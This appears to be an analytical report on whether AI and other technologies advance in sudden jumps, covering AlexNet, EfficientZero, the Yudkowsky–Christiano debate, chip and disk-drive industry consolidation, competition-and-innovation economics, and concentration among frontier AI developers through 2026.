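AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, did not come from a rich entrant. Three people at the University of Toronto built it and trained it for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Programs in the contest had to label photographs, and an image counted as mislabelled if the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images (15.3% with extra training data), while the runner-up mislabelled 26.2%.

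AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal, all below the ten-year threshold. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year, nearly four years' worth of progress, which put it about three years ahead of the trend. The logarithm and the reciprocal are probably fairer measures, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. But all three calculations use a trend with only two points, which is too few to show its shape.

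The progress after AlexNet was at least as important as AlexNet's own jump. The best error rate fell by about 9% between 2010 and 2011, by 36% in AlexNet's year, and then by an average of 40% a year until 2015, when it reached 3.6%. The more accurate of two human labellers had an error rate of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. AlexNet therefore began a much faster trend, like the jumps that Grace found at the start of faster periods in other technologies. Almost every leading entrant had switched to the same kind of network within two years.

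LeNet, an earlier network of the same kind, dates from 1998, but its developers had neither a large collection of labelled photographs nor cheap graphics chips to train it on them. The ImageNet database came out in 2009, so this improvement had been possible for at most about three years before somebody made it. Computer vision had plenty of researchers, but few worked on neural networks and the rest would probably not have tried them soon, so a small team with an unfashionable idea could get years ahead of the field without much money.

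### EfficientZero and the Atari games

In November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program by researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley that learned to play Atari video games on a benchmark allowing only 100,000 steps, or about two hours, of play per game. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. It was a large gain in a part of AI that he considered close to general intelligence, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same games.

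Rohin Shah first read the paper as reporting scores 1.7 to 1.8 times as high as the previous best, then corrected this to 2.7 to 2.8 times. Yudkowsky said a ratio of scores was almost meaningless and wanted to know how much more practice the previous best program would have needed to play as well. Gwern estimated about four times as much practice for the most sample-efficient version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan.

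Christiano didn't find a fourfold gain astonishing. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best method a year earlier, which had been perhaps four times as efficient as the best method the year before that. Gains of four, two and four times in successive years are uneven, but they are all part of one period of rapid improvement.

The formula for jumps supports him. If efficiency rose eightfold over the previous two years, a fourfold gain is about 1.3 years of progress. That gain took one year, so the jump is about four months. Christiano suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold, but even a tenfold gain would be a jump of about 1.2 years. These figures rely on guesses about a benchmark that was only about two years old, and a slower earlier trend would make the jump longer.

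Christiano also doubted that anybody had tried very hard to beat the record. MuZero had not been designed for such short practice and had never held the record on this benchmark. The previous best program, SPR, came from a much smaller academic group. EfficientZero combined SPR's strength in learning to predict what would happen next in a game with MuZero's strength in planning, and added several other techniques. Christiano thought that combining the earlier methods alone would already have beaten the record by a good margin. He suggested that academic groups had not done this because MuZero's planning method was hard to reimplement.

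#### Why hadn't DeepMind done it?

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, said that the improvement seemed obvious to try and that people had been talking about it since about 2018, so she was confused that DeepMind hadn't done it. Richard Ngo saw a possible problem for Christiano's theory. DeepMind seemed to believe that learning from little practice was an important step towards general AI. If competition makes progress smooth because people work directly towards general AI, DeepMind's neglect of such a step counts against the theory.

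Christiano answered that learning an Atari game in two hours was not a very interesting problem and had little to do with how people learn such games. He thought there was an even chance that DeepMind agreed. Ngo asked why it had then put so much work into Atari. Christiano replied that Atari offers many problems, most of them more interesting than this one, and that the games were a shrinking part of DeepMind's work. Shah thought DeepMind was large enough for some of its researchers to disagree with Christiano. He speculated that the change might have made the program worse at board games, while DeepMind wanted one algorithm for everything.

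Christiano said that if DeepMind had spent as much effort on this benchmark after MuZero as the EfficientZero team did, and had made no significant progress, he would have given a similar new project only a 10 to 20% chance of a big advance. That project's success would then have moved him somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view.

Yudkowsky felt that Christiano's theory had to "defy or excuse" each such event. Christiano disagreed because he had never ruled these events out. He thought Yudkowsky could gain little by citing single events that Christiano would have given a 10% probability. To do better, Yudkowsky would have to give such events a higher probability in advance without losing more than he gained on the other 90% of cases, in which researchers make only modest progress. Christiano offered to bet on future AI results, but Yudkowsky said it was hard to find an event about which they disagreed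 strongly enough.

Yudkowsky's better argument was that most of the benchmarks that had improved smoothly were not profitable either. If Christiano could set EfficientZero aside because few people cared about the task, he should not count the smooth benchmarks in his favour. Christiano replied that most things people work hard on do improve gradually. The objection still limits how much anyone can learn from academic benchmarks, because Christiano's theory makes strong predictions only about fields with a lot of money in them, and hardly any AI benchmark before 2021 belonged to such a field.

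### How Christiano ranked the fields

Christiano then said it was "definitely a load-bearing assumption" of his forecast that world-changing AI would come by a mainstream path. He ranked several fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari games from little practice, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected work on anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than the last of these, and considered EfficientZero's area at least a thousand times more neglected.

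Even the most crowded fields in this ranking were small by industrial standards. Two months earlier, Christiano had estimated worldwide research spending on computer hardware at around 100 billion dollars a year. He also estimated that language modelling was 3 to 4 orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. If the hardware figure is right for semiconductors, language modelling was a field of roughly 10 to 100 million dollars a year. The field has grown enormously since.

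He did not require the decisive method to be the most profitable way of doing anything. He thought a new approach would excite a great many investors even if it needed four times as much data as the best existing one on tasks people care about. He would be seriously troubled by a major AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. For instance, he would have been very surprised if the Atari result had turned out to be the missing ingredient that made robots work.

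The ranking makes Christiano's view easier to test, but it includes no threshold for how crowded a field must be before large jumps become rare. He also did not place Go or protein folding on it. Protein folding's position would depend heavily on whether one counts research groups or the money behind the largest project.

### What separated the jumps from the steady progress

All four advances combined parts that other people had already published, so rivals could copy them quickly. Winning brought prestige but little direct revenue, so none of these fields had attracted the kind of investment that Christiano expects around powerful AI. These cases can support his claim that small fields sometimes jump, but they are little evidence about whether large fields do.

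The number of developers does not predict which fields jumped. Protein folding had about a hundred groups and a very large gap between first and second place. The Atari benchmark had a handful of serious attempts and, on Christiano's figures, hardly any jump. One reason is that the Atari benchmark was new and efficiency was already rising several-fold every year, so even a large gain amounted to little more than a year of progress. Go programs had been improving more slowly, and scores on the hardest proteins had barely been improving.

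The other difference is how much the newcomer changed the way people worked on the problem. DeepMind's Go team was 15 or 20 times the size of the teams behind most rival programs. For protein folding, DeepMind put an unusually large team on a single design. AlexNet used a method that most of the field had dismissed. EfficientZero came from academics who combined the two leading methods with about the same resources as others had.

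The worked model gives a similar picture for Go, where DeepMind resembles the fast newcomer facing a lone incumbent. It suggests that a jump of this kind depends on how much more effort a newcomer can bring than everyone already in the field combined. A few developers who already spend as much as anyone could raise would leave little room for such a jump, while a hundred poorly funded ones might leave a lot. AlexNet is the exception, because it needed only two graphics cards and an idea that the others weren't using.

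## Computer chips and disk drives: industries reduced to a few makers

When we compare ships with aeroplanes, or Go with protein folding, we can't separate the effect of the number of developers from the other differences between the fields. Logic chips (the processors that do a computer's calculations) and hard disk drives (which store data magnetically on spinning disks) allow a cleaner comparison, because most makers left each industry while its goal stayed the same. Each industry now has three makers at the frontier.

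### Logic chips

Chip makers label each generation of their technology with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 14 nm or 5 nm. The labels once matched a dimension of the transistor, but they are now mostly marketing. In a full generation, engineers aimed to shrink the main spacings on a chip to 0.7 times their former size, which roughly halves the area of a circuit (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and doubles transistor density.

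These counts come from the lists of companies in WikiChip's *Technology Node*:

| Generation | Approximate start | Companies with a factory for it |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 27 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 14 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 10 |
| 32 and 28 nm | 2009–2010 | 6 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 3 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 |

The early counts are high because they include companies that reached a chip generation years late. The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts a dozen makers at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. The three are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. GlobalFoundries, which took over the factories of the processor company AMD, cancelled its 7 nm programme in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese company SMIC has made 7 nm chips, but in 2023 the Hoover Institution counted only TSMC, Samsung and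 Intel as able to make chips below 10 nm on a commercial scale.

Transistor density kept to its trend through much of this decline. By Intel's own figures, its chips had 3.3 million transistors per square millimetre at 45 nm, 7.5 million at 32 nm, 15.3 million at 22 nm and 37.5 million at 14 nm. That was an elevenfold gain from 2007 to 2014, or a doubling every two years, the pace known as Moore's Law. Over the same years the number of companies at the leading edge fell from about ten to about six.

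Progress has since slowed. TSMC's 7 nm chips of 2018 had about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, 2.4 times as many as Intel's 14 nm chips of 2014, so density was doubling about every three years. For its 3 nm generation, TSMC cut its target from the usual doubling to a gain of 1.6 times, according to TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*. Memory cells on the same chips would improve by less than 1.3 times. At the old pace, a gain of 1.6 times would have taken about 1.4 years, but it took TSMC about two and a half.

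The cost of a transistor stopped falling even earlier. Milind Shah of Google found that it had been roughly flat since TSMC began mass production at 28 nm in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* reports that the cost is now rising at TSMC's newest generations.

Whether the cost per transistor is rising depends on the price of a wafer, the silicon disc on which makers print chips. Simon-Kucher expects a 2 nm wafer to cost about $30,000, compared with roughly $20,000 at 3 nm. PhoneArena cites a Taiwanese report that 3 nm wafers already cost $25,000 to $27,000. TSMC promises about 15% more transistors in the same area at 2 nm. With 2 nm wafers at $30,000, a transistor would cost about 30% more than at 3 nm if 3 nm wafers cost $20,000, and about the same if they cost what the Taiwanese report claims.

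Progress in chips slowed as makers left, but it did not become more erratic. Transistors stopped getting cheaper when about six companies were still at the leading edge, so the later exits cannot explain the stall. More likely, rising costs caused the exits, since each new generation needed a more expensive factory and no longer made transistors cheaper.

### Why three makers could keep chips close to trend

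The companies that stayed spent far more than their predecessors. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If total effort matters more than the number of developers, this increase alone could explain why the industry missed few possible improvements.

Much of the work also happens outside the chip makers. To draw a circuit, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest detail it can draw in one exposure is roughly

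smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k is a factor of about 0.3 that depends on the rest of the process. Older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print details as small as about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33, which brings the limit down to about 12 nm. The OECD considers extreme ultraviolet machines necessary for making chips at 5 nm and below, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds them.

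ASML sells the same machines to all three leading chip makers, so an advance in lithography soon reaches the whole industry, and no chip maker can get far ahead through lithography alone. But a delay at ASML also holds up all its customers. Its extreme ultraviolet machines entered mass production around 2019, more than a decade later than the industry had hoped. Intel, TSMC and Samsung had all bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for the work, so the three rivals had backed the same technology. While they waited, chip makers exposed each layer several times on older machines. This was expensive, but it kept density rising, so the new machines did not bring a large jump in density when they arrived.

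The industry also had a joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which gave companies and their suppliers common targets for each generation. WikiChip describes the names of the generations as a self-fulfilling prophecy driven by Moore's Law. Makers also planned smaller steps, shrinking lengths by another 10% about 18 months after a full generation, which raises density by about 23%. These in-between versions have become regular, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. A common timetable makes progress more even, but it also makes the developers' bets more alike.

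Customers gave the leaders a strong reason to keep to the timetable, because makers of phones and AI processors will pay for the newest chips as soon as they exist. EMSNow reports that TSMC's revenue per wafer rose 13% between 2014 and 2019. Over the same period it fell 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at the Taiwanese maker UMC and 19% at SMIC, none of which made chips more advanced than 12 or 14 nm. By 2022 TSMC earned more than half its revenue from its 7 nm and 5 nm lines.

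### What Intel's delays did to the frontier

Intel led the industry until the mid-2010s. It began making 14 nm chips in 2014 and planned to follow them with 10 nm chips in 2016, but did not ship the 10 nm chips in large numbers until 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one generation, using the older lithography machines. If transistor density doubles every two years, a 2.7-fold gain should take 2.9 years. Intel took five, which put it about two years behind its own trend.

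The frontier was set back less, because TSMC had been selling comparable chips since 2018. Despite the names, Intel's 10 nm generation is about as dense as other companies' 7 nm. TSMC moved to 5 nm in 2020. Intel planned to ship its next full generation in 2023, and TechInsights judged this would still leave it half a generation behind the leaders.

If Intel had been the only maker, the densest chips on the market would have stayed the same for five years and then improved 2.7-fold at once, an unusually large step. The formula for jumps in years would still give a negative number, because the new chips would have been behind trend. Losing developers can therefore make progress lumpier in a way that this formula does not measure.

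Intel's competitor AMD shows how much depended on TSMC. AMD designs its chips but no longer makes them, and it had expected GlobalFoundries to make its 7 nm processors until GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm. In 2019, according to EMSNow, TSMC was the only company making 7 nm chips purely for outside customers. Samsung also made chips for others, but sold its own products as well.

If each maker independently has a 20% chance of stalling badly in any one generation, the chance that all of them stall is less than one in 10,000 with six makers, 0.8% with three, 4% with two and 20% with one. The real risk with three makers is higher because a failure at ASML, which they all depend on, would hold up all three.

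### Hard disk drives

Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied 20 years in which the disk-drive industry shrank from about a dozen makers to three, mostly through mergers. One industry veteran told them that companies bought their competitors because it was cheaper than fighting them.

Counting companies understates how concentrated the industry became, because the survivors differed in size. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Dividing one by the index gives an effective number of companies, which accounts for unequal sizes but not for companies making similar bets. Figures in a 2019 presentation by Igami and Uetake work out to about 12 effective makers in 1985, 4 in 2011 and 2.6 in 2013.

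Igami and Uetake studied how each maker's incentive to innovate depended on the number of rivals. They had quarterly data on prices, sales and market shares from the trade publisher TrendFocus, and a monthly record of mergers, innovations, entries and exits. They estimated that buyers purchase about 1% more storage when the price falls by 1%. They inferred each maker's costs from its market share, since drives are so alike that a maker with a bigger share probably has lower costs.

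Igami and Uetake then modeled the industry as a game. In each period, at most one company, chosen at random, can innovate, buy a rival, quit or do nothing. The companies look ahead to the end of the industry, assumed to come in 2025, so the game can be solved backwards from that year. Igami and Uetake looked for the costs of innovating and merging that made choices in the game match the real choices as closely as possible.

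The incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of makers went from one to three, then levelled off. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Igami and Uetake put the levelling-off at four or five makers. They explained that a strong company hardly cares whether its thirteenth competitor survives, and a weak one will probably quit anyway. In their 2016 draft, they found that beyond three makers the incentive kept rising slowly for the most productive companies but often fell for the least productive.

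Igami and Uetake also simulated the industry's history under different merger rules. Their baseline rule, which is close to what American regulators have done, blocks any merger that would leave fewer than three makers. It produced about 49 innovations. Allowing mergers all the way to a monopoly cut the number to about 45, and blocking any merger once six makers remained raised it to about 50. The average position of the technological frontier barely changed. One reason is that blocking a merger does not keep a failing company in business.

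The 2016 draft applies an elaborate method to little data: six mergers, about 25 innovations, five exits and one entry. Only three makers remained by the end, so estimates of what one or two makers would do depend heavily on the model. In the game, an innovation moves a company up through levels that are fixed in advance, so the game can show how often companies move up but not whether a smaller industry would take bigger steps.

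The industry measures technical progress by areal density, the amount of data that fits into a square inch of disk. Under a rule of thumb called Kryder's Law, density doubles about every 12 months. It grew roughly that fast around 2000, after IBM introduced a much more sensitive reading head. Growth then slowed to about 40% a year in the later 2000s and to between 10 and 15% a year after 2010. In Igami and Uetake's draft data, the price of a gigabyte fell from a high of $179 to a low of 3 cents between 1996 and mid-2015, halving roughly every year and a half.

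Density was therefore rising fastest while the industry still had many makers, and it rose more slowly as they disappeared. The main reason for the slowdown was probably a physical limit rather than mergers, because growth had already slowed before Seagate bought Samsung's drive business in 2011 and Western Digital bought Hitachi's in 2012. Makers increase density by shrinking the magnetic grains on the disk, but very small grains lose their magnetisation from ordinary heat. Some materials hold their magnetisation better, but a normal head cannot write on them. Seagate's solution, which heats each spot with a laser during writing, took more than 20 years to get from research to large-scale sales.

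The small number of makers left buyers more exposed to disruptions. Floods in Thailand in 2011 stopped several factories that made drives and their parts. Igami and Uetake's estimates suggest that the stoppages raised drive prices by 30 to 70%.

### Arrow, Schumpeter and the incentive to innovate

The disk-drive study is part of a long debate among economists over whether competition encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that firms invest in innovation because they hope to earn monopoly profits. If rivals can copy a new product immediately, its price falls to the cost of making it, and the innovator cannot recover what it spent on research.

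Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopoly has less to gain from innovating because it already earns a profit. Suppose an invention would bring its owner $150 million a year. A monopolist that earns $100 million from the old product would gain only $50 million, while a newcomer would gain the full $150 million. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist also has something to lose if a newcomer invents first. Suppose the invention is too modest to drive the old product off the market, so a newcomer that got it first would share the market with the monopolist and each would earn $40 million a year. The newcomer would gain $40 million a year and the monopolist would lose $60 million, so the monopolist has the stronger reason to invent first.

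Igami (2017) found that established disk-drive makers innovated less than newcomers, even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to keep newcomers out. Their reluctance to compete with their own existing products explained at least 57% of the gap. Whether developers have existing products to protect may therefore matter as much as how many developers there are.

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimated that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster without AMD. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to make new chips clearly better than the ones it has already sold to persuade people to upgrade. But without AMD, higher prices would have cost buyers about $12 billion a year. Even taken at face value, the estimate implies that Intel's pace would have changed very little if it had lost its only major rival.

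### The inverted U

The best-known attempt to reconcile Schumpeter with Arrow is *Competition and Innovation*, by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005). They studied 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per company in each industry, with patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin, so 0.95 means a margin of 5%.

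Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, which gives a curve shaped like an upside-down U. In their preferred version, the expected number of patents is proportional to

exp(387.46 × c − 204.55 × c²)

where c is the measure of competition. The curve peaks at c = 0.947, a margin of a little over 5%, which is close to the middle of their sample. At a margin of 10%, the formula gives about 36% fewer patents than at the peak, and at a margin of 1% about 31% fewer.

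Innovation can affect competition as well as the reverse. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that affected some industries sooner than others, including privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority. They still found an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation.

They explained it with a model in which each industry has two companies. Suppose a company that is one step ahead earns 100 and its rival earns nothing. If the two are level and compete gently, each might earn 40, so getting ahead is worth 60. If they compete fiercely and each earns only 10, getting ahead is worth 90, so both try harder. But fierce competition also gives a company that has fallen behind less to gain from catching up, because drawing level brings it 10 instead of 40.

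Which effect dominates depends on how often the companies are level. Level companies have little reason to innovate when competition is weak, so industries stay level most of the time and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is fierce, one company quickly pulls ahead and the laggards give up, so one company is usually in front and more competition slows innovation. The model also predicts a wider technological gap between leaders and followers where competition is stronger, and the British data confirmed this.

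Later studies disagree about the shape of the relationship between competition and innovation. In *Competition and Innovation* (2013), Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers and suggested that British companies may have been more evenly matched. Juan Correa found a positive relationship in the British data up to 1982 and none afterwards. The break coincided with the creation of a new American patent court, which would matter because the study counted American patents.

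Griffith and Van Reenen reviewed this literature in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021) and judged that the inverted U had held up reasonably well, though on average more competition went with more innovation. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so she is not a neutral judge, but their review includes contrary results. Studies from Switzerland, the Netherlands and France support the inverted U, while studies from Sweden and Japan raise doubts about it.

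The most direct evidence comes from events that changed the number of competitors. Griffith and Van Reenen report that innovation rose substantially after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s. They also cite a study of American cartels that found more innovation while companies were colluding than after prosecutors stopped them. Its author thought the extra profits had helped the companies pay for research.

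### Rates and steps

The claim about smooth progress concerns how evenly innovation arrives, but nearly all of this work measures how much of it happens. A hundred patents with one citation each and one patent with a hundred citations would give about the same citation-weighted count, but only the single patent suggests a jump. The model by Aghion and colleagues assumes that every innovation is the same size and that a follower automatically copies the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances again, so no company can ever be more than one step ahead.

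The rate of innovation still matters indirectly, because it affects how long improvements wait before a maker takes them up. In the worked model, the last few exits lengthen that wait far more than the earlier ones, even if every survivor keeps searching at the same rate. If a sole survivor searched at half the rate, its wait would double from five years to ten, and a fast newcomer could then leap ahead by up to ten years. Igami and Uetake found that the incentive to innovate falls most steeply below three makers, which suggests that the last exits would lengthen the wait even more than the model implies.

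## Frontier AI: is the number of developers really shrinking?

More companies train language models than ever before, and more of them come close to the best. People often expect the number of developers to shrink, as it did in computer chips and disk drives, because each generation of models costs more to develop than the last. The five American developers with the most computing power were the same at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, although one of them has since begun renting much of that power to its rivals.

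### Everyone who trains a language model

The broadest counts have risen very quickly. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

Other lists are much longer. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) reports that 95 organisations released their first model in 2023, bringing the total to more than 110. Depending on the list, there were either nine developers or more than a hundred at the start of 2024. Nearly half of the models on the longer list came from small organisations or ones that released a single model, and few of these organisations are likely to advance the frontier.

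Use has spread out as well, at least among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their dominance of downloads, while the share going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. But people often download a model because it is small and cheap to run, so downloads are a poor measure of who is ahead.

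The OECD also counts the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, and that number rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A model is on this frontier if no other model offers the same quality for less money. Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10, B scores 50 and costs $1, and C scores 45 and costs $2. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is better and cheaper. The eight developers therefore include some whose models are good value but not the most capable. The count is still a useful sign of competition. Models usually stay on this frontier for only a few months, and the price of a given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

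### First place and the distance behind it

On the Arena website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Six developers have held first place since 2023, according to Midgard Finance's *AI Model Tracker*, which compiles the site's rankings. That number can never fall, because it still includes a former leader that stops competing.

In the summer of 2026 the Arena ranked 26 developers, of which 12 were American and 12 Chinese. Anthropic had the seven highest-rated models. OpenAI ranked sixth, behind Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot. Arena votes don't cover long tasks that models carry out with tools, a growing part of AI use, so OpenAI's rank is a poor guide to its overall position.

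The number of developers close to the leader matters more than the total number. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the top of the Arena leaderboard has become more crowded over time, and that customers of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, now spread their use over more developers.

Their explanation is diminishing returns. Each developer divides its investment among abilities such as mathematics, coding and science, and another dollar buys more improvement where a developer is weak than where it is strong. Developers do improve fastest in the categories where they lag. They also keep some of their particular strengths, so their models have become similarly good but not interchangeable.

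Time is another measure of the distance. The research institute Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. According to its *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed model had six to seven months earlier.

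The true lag is probably longer, since the leading companies don't release some of their best models. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) mentions systems that their developers consider too sensitive to release. Followers can also be close without ever leading. When the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, assessed Chinese models in 2026, they had reached the Arena's top five but had never held first place.

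### The effective number of developers

As with disk-drive makers, the effective number of developers corrects for unequal size, though not for similar bets. It depends on each developer's share of some total:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If four developers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the squares of those shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. The effective number is 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3. Four equal developers would give exactly 4. If two developers had 45% each and 45 others divided the remaining 10% equally, the effective number would be about 2.5, although a simple count would give 47.

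For frontier AI, the best available data on companies' shares are for computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives estimates for five American companies, in thousands of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, or their equivalent in other chips. The estimates include computing power used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Likely range, end of 2025 |
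|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,740 | 1,250–2,190 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,580 | 1,010–2,550 |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 840–1,720 |
| Meta | 248 | 996 | 610–1,640 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 203 | 635 | 590–790 |
| Total | 1,464 | 6,141 | |
| Effective number | 4.6 | 4.5 | |

By this measure, the field didn't concentrate in 2025. All five companies at least tripled their computing power, and the total grew more than fourfold. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share rose from about 40% to 48%, but Google DeepMind's share shrank, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

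These estimates are rough, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips between AI research and other work such as choosing advertisements. If Google DeepMind had 2.55 million H100s at the end of 2025, the effective number would be 4.1. A difference of 0.1 between the two years is therefore too small to be meaningful.

The estimates also leave out every Chinese developer, because Epoch AI has so far covered only American ones (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Adding even quite small competitors would raise the effective number of developers. With six Chinese companies at a hypothetical 100,000 H100s each, the number for 2025 would be 5.4.

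The effective number probably fell in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres by the end of the year, up from 1.9 and about 1.4 respectively. The effective number would be about 4 if that gives each of them 7 million H100s, Google DeepMind and Meta triple theirs, and SpaceXAI still has the 1.1 million it had in the middle of the year.

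### Who can pay

Developing a frontier model costs more in experiments than in the final training run. In late 2025, a run for a frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could soon approach a billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. Many large companies could afford that, but far fewer can afford the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including roughly $8 billion on computing. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

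Leading AI developers are spending more and more on computing. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

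Both companies can attempt this because their revenue is growing very fast. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. They found that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Investors also lend and invest in expectation of future growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plans and concludes that lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier computing.

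Google and Meta can pay for a frontier research programme from their existing businesses, and so could Amazon and Microsoft. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Somewhat more companies could therefore pay for such a programme than run one.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the six leading Chinese companies together earned about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned from AI. Some of them, such as Alibaba, have other large businesses, so they could spend more than their AI revenue suggests. The best Chinese open-weight models are still only months behind the frontier, so a developer can stay fairly close with much less AI revenue.

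### Chips, clouds and the computing power nobody at the frontier uses

A new developer needs computing power, and the frontier companies probably don't use most of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, and that the five big American developers together had probably used less than half. The newer estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million H100s, about 38% of the roughly 16 million that were probably running then. If chips take longer to install than Epoch AI assumes, only 12 million were running and the share is about half. The remaining chips serve cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that recommend videos or advertisements.

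Renting that spare capacity is getting harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions estimates that the amount of text AI models could generate is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. OpenAI and Anthropic are also taking a growing share of the supply. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their total quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would reach 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five.

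The supply of chips and data centres is far more concentrated than the development of models. In 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips and three cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market, according to figures that the OECD quotes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power and Google alone owns about a quarter. These figures come without earlier ones for comparison, so they don't show whether concentration is increasing.

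This concentration makes developers dependent on each other, though it doesn't by itself reduce their number. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which both own competing developers, and Google is also an investor in Anthropic. Nvidia owns stakes in Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI, according to Midgard Finance. The OECD worries that companies that own the infrastructure could favour their own models or refuse to serve rivals. If that happened, several developers could fall behind at the same time.

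### Comebacks, retreats and newcomers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still led frontier AI in late 2026. Meta had seemed to be dropping out of the race a year earlier. It never released the largest of its Llama 4 models, and in 2025 it spent $15 billion on a deal to hire the head of the data company Scale AI, along with large sums to hire other researchers. In August 2026, a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind.

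In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a model that the company described as leading on personal and professional tasks that an AI carries out by itself. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reported that Meta's new models matched or beat the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic on Meta's own benchmarks. Even if independent tests are less favorable, Meta is still competing. A lab with a rich parent company can fall behind for a year or more and pay to catch up, which a start-up usually can't do.

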